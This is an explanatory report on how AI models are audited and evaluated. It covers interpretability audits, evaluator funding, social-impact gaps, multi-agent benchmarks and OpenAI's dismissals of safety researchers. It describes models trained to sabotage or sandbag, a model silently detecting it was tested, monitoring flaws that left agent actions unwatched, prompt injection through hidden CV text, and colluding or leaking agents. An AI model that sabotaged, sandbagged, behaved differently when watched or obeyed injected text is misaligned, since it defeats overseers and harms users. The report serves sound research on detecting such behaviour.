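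Planted behaviours may differ from natural ones, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that ordinary models make on their own. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor had to say whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) than with the transcript alone.

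This result is more persuasive because Karvonen helped create activation oracles and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which created the natural-language autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the mistake, but the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the detail caused the mistake for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The predictor could only read the model's internal activity, so the result isn't evidence against steering or other methods that change that activity.

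Behavioural audits have done well when a model doesn't hide its intentions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly, while the automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. Some transcripts contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but the auditor's summaries had lost the evidence from individual transcripts.

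### What changed in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. According to Machine Herald (2026), the autoencoders led researchers to faulty training data that paired some prompts with untranslated foreign-language replies. This was useful to find because such examples could teach a model to answer in the wrong language.

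The audit also affected how far the other tests could be trusted. Noqta reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, without saying so, in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would have missed this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a figure below 1% for real conversations. The gap may partly reflect subject matter, because ordinary conversations contain less code. All three figures assume that the descriptions are accurate.

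*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* says that the researchers corroborated the audit's findings by independent methods. They also tested the tool on a misaligned Claude model with the same sort of hidden motivation as in the 2025 game. Machine Herald quotes Anthropic as saying that an AI auditor with no access to the training data succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without the tool and in 12–15% with it. That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of trials. The tool can evidently help a lab debug a model, which is easier than certifying that a model has no hidden aims.

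### Why the work stays inside labs

The most obvious obstacle is that the weights are kept secret, since they are what a thief would most want to steal. Tlaie and Farrell worry about theft by governments as well as by ordinary criminals.

Another obstacle is that researchers usually have to train tools such as sparse autoencoders afresh for each model, which is expensive. Zhong and colleagues chose a model with only two billion parameters partly because tools for it already existed. An outside tester who gets a new frontier model for four days doesn't have time to train them.

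Specialists are scarce too. Samuel Marks of Anthropic helped lead the company's 2025 game and co-authored AuditBench, AISI's game, the study of natural mistakes and the sabotage audit, so his assumptions could affect all five.

There is also no agreed pass mark. OpenAI's biology tests have cut-offs, however uncertain, but nobody has settled what score on a deception probe should stop a release. Testers would first need to know how often their method misses a bad model. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, they would need 29 successes in a row, because

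$$0.9^{29}\approx 0.047.$$

The sabotage audit caught all three planted flaws, but that result is also consistent with a method that catches only 37% of them. Even a test with 29 planted flaws would help only if they resembled flaws that arise by accident.

### Letting outsiders in safely

Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. An evaluator could send Porter's maker a probe, for example, and get back only the scores. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, could run the probe without showing the evaluator the weights. Differential privacy would add noise to the results so that they revealed less about the underlying data. The evaluator would also need proof that the company had run the probe on the right model, and Tlaie and Farrell's technical solutions include checks on inputs and outputs.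 A lab can further limit its exposure by sharing only what each method needs. A sparse autoencoder may need activity from only one layer, while tracing a whole computation needs much more.

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work but thought it wasn't yet feasible. Labs have since shown that it is feasible, at least on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood visited OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new flaws in the monitoring system, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

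The visitors studied code and documents, but the same precautions would work for activations. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The visitors had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI redacted, so the precautions protected the company's secrets but made the work considerably harder for anyone else to check.

### Who works on this outside the labs

Goodfire, the interpretability company in OpenAI's November 2026 pilots, is the clearest example of a company outside the labs doing this work. Its researchers will study a model's internal signals during training, looking for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. Goodfire calls this model forensics, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

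ITPro reports that the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Zvi thinks the project looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent audit. Goodfire also has commercial ties to the labs. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among its investors, and IT之家 repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion when it raised money in February. Its managers reportedly thought it would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several labs as customers.

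Transluce develops tools for outside investigators, some of which work on text alone. Its AI investigators, mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, learn to find prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. AISI's blue team used Docent, a Transluce program that summarises long transcripts. AISI has a substantial team of its own, and ten of the 13 people who wrote up the sandbagging game worked there.

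Universities can do white-box research without a lab's permission on models whose weights are public. Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon have released all 720 of their models, so anyone can repeat the experiment or try a new tool. Anthropic has released versions of its natural-language autoencoder for popular open models. Plenty of interpretability research therefore happens outside the labs, but outsiders seldom get to apply it to the labs' closed models before release.

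### Reliable enough for an audit?

Sceptics can point to a long run of disappointments in interpretability. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after early successes in 2023, but feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful tasks such as detecting lies. An audit also has to avoid flagging harmless models. AISI's blue team gave all three honest models at least a 91% chance of underperforming on purpose. A lab that acted on the team's estimates would have delayed three good models and released a bad one.

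One reply is that the test models were faulty. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. To limit the damage, they suggest averaging the trained weights $W_t$ with the original ones $W_0$,

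$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_t,$$

where a smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behaviour. Some of the poor results in Pando may therefore say more about the models than about the tools. But this doesn't explain why the tools failed on the natural mistakes that Karvonen and colleagues studied, because nobody had planted anything in those models. Narrow training can also leave obvious traces that make tools look better than they are.

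The tools are also improving. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its method beat other interpretability tools at extracting secrets from models, and matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three tasks. An auditor could reasonably use such a tool to decide where to look, then confirm any finding by testing the model's behaviour. The auditor learns much less if the tool finds nothing.

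In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that large language models are far easier to read than researchers had thought. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a large model, have one main job. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes it but calls interpretability "very far from being solved". Knowing what most neurons do wouldn't by itself show whether they combine to give the model a hidden aim. Other researchers can check Cammarata's estimate because the model's weights are public.

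## Deployed products, social harms and other areas with little testing

Labs, government institutes and nonprofits mostly test frontier models for severe risks, while vendors mostly look for security holes in finished products. This testing wouldn't normally reveal whether a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, or how much a company paid the people who labelled violent images for its model. Academics study some of these harms, but they rarely have access to companies' internal information.

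### Seven social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers and outsiders publish about seven effects of AI models on society. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models, the latest from autumn 2025, and 248 later sources such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources.

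The researchers graded every report from 0 to 3 on each impact: 0 if it left the impact out, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a benchmark score with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to interpret it. The grades measure how fully a report described a test, not the quality of the test.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the comparison is unfair to developers. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each impact, so a paper on bias wasn't marked down for ignoring energy use, but a developer got a zero for everything its report left out. The counts for each impact are more informative, though a single outside study can contribute several results because each model it tested counts separately.

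| Impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Outside results found |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or stereotyped output | 67% | 465 |
| Hateful, violent or otherwise sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 65% | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

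An ordinary account is enough to test a chatbot for stereotypes, but not to find out what its developer pays moderators. Outsiders can estimate energy use if they know the hardware and the location, but one interviewee said that some computing providers won't disclose even a data centre's postcode. Outsiders also concentrate on well-known models, mostly American and then Chinese ones, so less popular models get little attention from anyone.

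Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The evidence that reporting on bias has declined is weaker. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for the newest model in the study. However, the average for all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, which covered only 11 models. Some developers publish results after a model's release. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, by which time many businesses had already chosen it.

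The researchers also interviewed ten people: five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society group. One company employee said bias was "not a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another called the environment "a touchy subject". An academic thought companies focused on toxic content because they already saw it as a risk to their reputation.

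Some interviewees blamed a shortage of good tests. That may well explain the lack of reporting on privacy, but not the decline in environmental reporting, because developers used to publish those figures. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, and the interviewers showed them charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have influenced their answers. But employees had little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own companies.

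### Testing models or testing their uses

Even full reports on all seven impacts would describe models before anyone puts them to a particular use. Reuel and colleagues excluded deployed products from their study because these need tests designed for each setting, and model developers often don't know the setting well enough.

Recent American laws and bills would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI systems against set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that these plans concentrate too much on frontier models and catastrophic risks, so outside evaluation is developing with the same gap. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hiring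 tool that unfairly rejected 10,000 people would probably fall far below that threshold.

Their argument is based on who holds the evidence. The developer has "upstream" information, such as how it trained the model, what tests it ran and which version it supplied. The organisation using the model has "downstream" information, including logs, complaints and records of when staff overruled the system, although it often doesn't collect this. An evaluator may need both. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system, and when the state auditor asked for data, the agency couldn't provide it in a credible, complete and timely form.

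Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a test result applies only to the version, purpose, users and safeguards that the evaluator examined. A company may not need an independent check on a model that drafts emails, but may need one when the same model screens job applicants. They want the law to make developers share upstream information, under confidentiality rules, with anyone evaluating a deployed system. The deployer would learn how the model performs in its own setting without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The EU's AI Act already requires model providers to give some information to companies that build on their models. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote this kind of evaluation, so they would benefit from more of it, though the Michigan case is still real.

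The opposing argument is that evaluators protect more people by testing the few models that most products depend on. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They note that this could simplify evaluation. If AISI finds a jailbreak and the lab retrains the model to resist it, every product that uses the new version can benefit, including those whose makers would never have paid for a test. A bank also has no sensible way to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

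This argument is strong for catastrophic risks, but it covers only the risks that come with the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies. Even a model's own safety is hard to reduce to a single verdict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models through four benchmarks covering harmful requests, prompt injection and misaligned goals. The rankings agreed no better than chance would predict, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measure different things, but a buyer who chose the model that best refused harmful requests would have learned little about how well it resisted hidden instructions.

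Nothing prevents both kinds of testing in principle. They compete because evaluators are few and already short of time.

### A bank screens job applicants

Suppose the bank that bought Porter also uses Porter's model to rank job applicants. The model has passed all its release tests. The table roughly shows who would test what.

| Question | Who would probably test it |
|---|---|
| Could the model help someone build a weapon or break into a network? | The lab, AISI and specialists such as SecureBio |
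| Does it deceive its users or cheat on tasks? | The lab, and evaluators such as Apollo and METR |
| Would it obey hidden text in a CV telling it to rank that applicant first? | The lab tests the model; a vendor tests the bank's tool |
| Could one applicant get another's personal details? | A vendor |
| Does the model generally associate certain jobs with men? | Academics and some labs |
| Does the tool reject more women for this bank's vacancies? | An auditor where the law requires one, as in New York City; otherwise only the bank, if it chooses to |
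| Do recruiters notice bad rankings and overrule them? | Probably nobody |
| Do the rankings change when the lab updates the model? | Probably nobody |
| Would the rejected applicants have done the job well? | Almost certainly nobody |

The lab can't settle the question about women in advance, because the answer depends on how the bank uses the scores. Suppose the model's scores for men and women follow bell curves of the same width, but the average for women is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The bank interviews everyone above a cut-off $c$, measured in standard deviations above the men's average. If $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the women's selection rate divided by the men's is

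$$\frac{1-\Phi(c+0.2)}{1-\Phi(c)}.$$

If the bank interviews half the men, it interviews about 42% of the women, and the ratio is 0.84. If it has many applicants and interviews only the top 5% of men, it interviews about 3.3% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.65. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so whether the same model passes depends on the cut-off the bank uses.

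The last question in the table is harder for anyone to answer, because the bank sees how well the people it hired perform but not how those it turned away would have performed. It could interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants and count how many the recruiters would have hired. That would cost little compared with building a cyber range, but none of the usual testers would do it unless the bank asked.

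### Untested or just unpublished

Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they examined, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself rather than just the underlying model. The researchers recorded "none found" when they saw no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The lack of public information is therefore poor evidence that these agents went untested.

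An outside firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into the Breeze agents made by HubSpot, which sells business software, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results, so outsiders can't assess the testing. For Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks with little supervision, Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent and no record of outside testing arranged by the company. Independent security researchers tested Comet themselves and found several prompt-injection flaws in 2025.

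Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about their testing. CSET mentions proprietary data and the danger of revealing how a company checks its software for weaknesses. These reasons justify withholding the details of an unfixed flaw, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that a test took place, who ran it and which version they tested.

### Systems of many agents

Some companies now have AI agents that hand work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that pass their tests individually may still fail together, and that these failures often take time to develop. It recommends assembling the whole system in a controlled environment and letting the agents interact over many rounds.

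Researchers have started to test groups of AI agents. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 published benchmarks for the safety of AI agents and found nine that mainly concern groups. In one, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In another, which tested whether groups leaked private information, auditors who read only the system's final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations, because agents also leaked information in messages to one another. In a third, on simulated social platforms, fraud was about twice as common when the fraudulent agents could collude.

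All nine benchmarks use sandboxes and give the agents a limited set of tools, and none tests how one agent's error spreads through a system in real use. Many studies also can't show that interaction between agents caused the failures they found. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, identified 21 studies of attacks that would also make sense against a single agent. Only six compared the group with a single agent. Without that comparison, a researcher might attribute to interaction a weakness that each agent already had.

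Scale is another problem. The makers of *MASEval* (2026), a tool for evaluating groups of agents, have tested it with no more than five. A group of $n$ agents contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that could communicate, which is 10 pairs for five agents. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents, or 719,400 possible pairs. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but a test with five agents can't reveal much about what happens when hundreds of them do.

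The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is still little empirical evidence on whether interacting agents will collude or fail in the same way at once. Anka Reuel, who led the study of social impacts, told NPR that results become more variable with each step from model to system to many agents, and called the situation "a mess". Nearly all the published testing in this area is small-scale. Labs may well test their own agent systems privately, but Li and colleagues' review wouldn't have counted those tests.

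### Robots and scientific models

Li and colleagues found three benchmarks for the safety of AI models that control robots or other physical agents. SafeAgentBench gives a model 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, in simulated rooms. Models refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. AGENTSAFE tests perception, planning and action separately, and found that even models good at recognising hazards almost never refused the task. In IS-Bench, a model has to deal with risks in the right order as it works. Asking models to reason about safety first made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

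All three date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models might do better. The more lasting limitation is that the tests are mostly confined to simulated homes. They can show that a model would agree to do something dangerous, but not whether a real robot would detect a child behind it or stop in time. Manufacturers may test for this privately.

There is much less evidence on specialised scientific models, such as those that predict protein structures. CSET reported in 2025 that discussions of red teaming often left them out, and that testers hadn't yet tried some methods on them. It suggested this was because AI safety debates centre on general-purpose models, while scientific models have narrower uses and far fewer users. Having few users only partly reduces the risk, because even one expert could use a biological design model to cause harm. Many jailbreak tests also make little sense for a model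 that takes in a protein sequence and returns a structure, because it doesn't converse with users or refuse requests. Testers would have to assess what an expert could do with its output, which is closer to a capability evaluation. SecureBio's protein-design tasks for GPT-5.5 were similar, but they tested a general-purpose model's use of scientific software rather than the software itself.

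## Who pays outside evaluators and who controls what they publish

What outside evaluators test depends partly on who will pay them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the study that classed 68% of the evaluations in labs' system cards as internal, also traced the funding for the rest.

### Tracing 519 evaluations

The researchers matched all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Outside evaluators ran about 166, a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in different companies' cards, and some take money from the developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found significantly more overlap than chance would produce.

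Having one evaluator test several labs' models can be useful because readers can compare the results. But when evaluators share a donor, that donor's decision can weaken several of them at once.

The 68% figure counts every evaluation equally, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon counts as much as months of attacks on a lab's filters. The study also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A lab can leave an outside test out of its card, and a contractor may have agreed not to name its clients. People probably disclose awkward connections less often than harmless ones, so the study may well understate conflicts of interest.

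### What each kind of money encourages

| Who pays | Example | Main incentive or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Anthropic pays Accenture | The evaluator wants another contract |
| Philanthropy | Donors to METR | The evaluator studies what donors worry about, and shrinks if they lose interest |
| Investors | Backers of Vals AI | The evaluator has to grow, and labs are possible customers |
| Government | Britain pays for AISI | Politicians set the priorities and can cut the budget |
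| A pooled levy on labs | Only proposed so far | The evaluator answers to whoever runs the fund |
| Insurers | Firms that cover losses from AI | The insurer wants accurate tests, but only of losses it would have to pay for |

Evaluators have the most obvious conflict of interest when the lab they are evaluating pays them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an evaluator with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Fathom's Andrew Freedman fears that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff". SecureBio sometimes takes a fee that doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct pressure, but an evaluator paid this way may still hope for more work from the lab.

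Vals AI is a for-profit company with investors to satisfy. It raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown this year from eight employees to about 30.

METR relies mostly on donations. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because donors may spread commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than before. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, foundations and public bodies such as AISI among its funders.

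Philanthropic money can still come from the AI industry. According to The Next Web, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10% a year would mean $37 billion. Most of it would presumably go to causes other than testing AI, but even a small fraction would exceed everything evaluators now receive. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what happens if an AI company's own staff become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. A damning safety report could then lower the value of the shares that fund later reports.

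Donations are also irregular. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may be less serious than it looks, because $10 million would cover more than three years of spending at the 2024 rate and might have included grants meant to cover several years. But an organisation with such irregular income can't easily promise to keep six people inside a lab indefinitely.

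Even a regulator can rely on donors to pay for outside testing. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that would test AI models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office. Another grant pays for FAR.AI's work on the same subject.

Some evaluators sell services to subsidise public work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says on its *Support us* page that it tries to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would. It promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. These holdings are unlikely to change a test result, but financial auditors generally can't own shares in companies they audit.

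*A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a common fund that all frontier companies would pay into. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and the result of an evaluation, as long as the companies don't also choose which evaluator gets the money. Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. If the fund were voluntary, companies unhappy with its evaluators could stop contributing.

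Insurers have a more natural interest in accuracy, because one that underestimates a risk loses money. But if an accident causes a loss $L$ and the policy has a limit $M$, the insurer pays only

$$\min(L, M).$$

An insurer whose policy limit is $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurance is therefore better suited to smaller losses, such as those from leaked invoices, than to catastrophes.

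### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors had committed in total, though some of it may not be fees to Accenture.

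Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, its report could make work harder for Accenture colleagues who help clients use Claude.

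Accounting has had the same problem. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor also sold it consulting services.

Anthropic defends this funding by saying that the work is urgent and nobody has set up a better way to pay for it. It says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, and its deal with Accenture isn't exclusive, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* notes. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which is an advantage because the specialist nonprofits seldom examine AI inside a bank or a hiring department.

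This explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator, but not why it chose one with which it has a joint business. In October Anthropic set out four requirements for embedded evaluators. One, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, was that they have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it would still lose something if the relationship ended.

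Faculty also has narrower access and publication rights than METR, according to Reuters. So Faculty, which takes Anthropic's money, can say less in public than METR, which refuses it, even though a paid evaluator has more need to prove its independence.

### What the evaluators ask for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). All signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions, and as of December each was not fully met in at least one case.

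| Condition | What the letter asks for | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep editorial control; labs don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay according to the findings | Accenture's joint business with Anthropic |
| Differing views | Each lab embeds several expert organisations, which can say where they disagree | Anthropic gives employee-like access only to METR |
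| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Protection | Labs don't retaliate, and evaluators can rely on their funding even after an unflattering report | Anthropic says there is no settled funding system |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar work see, and can talk to employees privately | OpenAI restricts which staff assessors can talk to |

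The third condition lets labs redact material to protect "critical interests in intellectual property" and sets a time limit for the redaction process, but it doesn't specify who decides which interests are critical. Anthropic could perhaps have justified most of its redactions in METR's November report under this rule, so meeting the condition wouldn't necessarily let readers check an evaluator's reasoning.

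The rule against other business also leaves some room for argument because it doesn't define "significant", but a running joint venture in all but name would be hard to call insignificant. The signatories include the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, which could compete with Accenture for evaluation work. The rule is still a good one, even though it could help those two companies by excluding a much larger rival.

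Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He traces connections between many of the 12 member organisations, the AI companies, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. For example, Rajiv Dattani is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and used to advise Transluce. The Forum's letter lists him as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Page Hedley, who runs another member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work in this field.

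Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the labs, with evaluators paid by a charity funded by oil money. Other critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have made a narrower complaint, questioning METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement about companies and their executives doesn't directly answer that complaint.

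These connections don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and METR has published unflattering findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Shared funders probably have more influence on what evaluators study. Donors who worry about catastrophe will pay for tests of it, which is consistent with the shortage of tests for biased hiring tools. This influence could also work against the labs, because an evaluator whose donors fear AI might be too quick to find danger.

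However, Bak-Coleman's main point is about public trust, and his oil comparison works there because people outside the field can't easily tell a small community of specialists from a captured one. The Forum could answer part of his complaint by publishing each member's funders and staff connections in one place, which would be easier than finding experts with no connections.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

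An evaluator inside a lab relies heavily on employees for information, and they need to feel safe talking to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak dealt with the Hugging Face investigators for OpenAI before the company dismissed him. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believes he was actually dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

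Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with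 the matter allege that the three shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and it may have legal or privacy reasons not to. The two accounts may overlap, because a person whose job is to explain an incident to investigators has many chances to tell them something without authorisation. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality rules, but staff also need to know in advance what they can tell an evaluator. Korbak says he never learned what he had said wrong.

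Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It didn't, since METR was among the organisations with which it announced agreements in November. The effect on staff is harder to measure. CNBC quotes Balesni's claim that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If even a few of them believe that, an assessor with full permissions may hear less from staff than those permissions allow.

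### Refusing the money

METR refuses lab money, which removes one conflict of interest. Another remains because the company chooses its evaluator and, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, controls the terms whether it invites the evaluator or pays them.

When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it worked without payment and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit it, according to Tom's Guide. METR disclosed all this, though readers couldn't see what, if anything, Anthropic had changed.

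A simple calculation shows why access can matter as much as money. Suppose that an unflattering report lowers an evaluator's chance of another invitation by $d$. Let $F$ be the fee for the next job, and $A$ the value the evaluator places on the access itself, which can bring better research, new recruits and more donations. The expected cost of publishing the report is

$$d\,(F + A).$$

If an evaluator refuses payment, $F$ is zero. But if it is a nonprofit that exists to study frontier models, $A$ may be much larger than any fee, in which case most of the pressure remains. Only lowering $d$ can remove that pressure, and the lab controls $d$ as long as it decides which evaluators get access.

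METR's record suggests that $d$ has been small. It criticised Anthropic in May and got employee-like access in October. It helped investigate OpenAI's agents in the summer and got a pilot in the autumn. But both companies were under intense public pressure by then and would have looked bad if they had shut METR out. If a lab quietly didn't invite an evaluator back, there would be little trace of it in the public record.

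Refusing lab money still helps. With $71 million in commitments, METR can turn down bad terms or lose access to one lab without having to close. A small firm that gets most of its income from two labs can't do that, however honest its staff are. But philanthropic funding can't restore an evaluator's access to a lab once that access is lost.

### Researchers without an invitation

Some researchers test models without any agreement with the company. They choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish, but they work through the same black-box interface as customers. They may also break the company's terms of use, because a serious jailbreak attempt can look like misuse. The company could close their accounts or threaten to sue.

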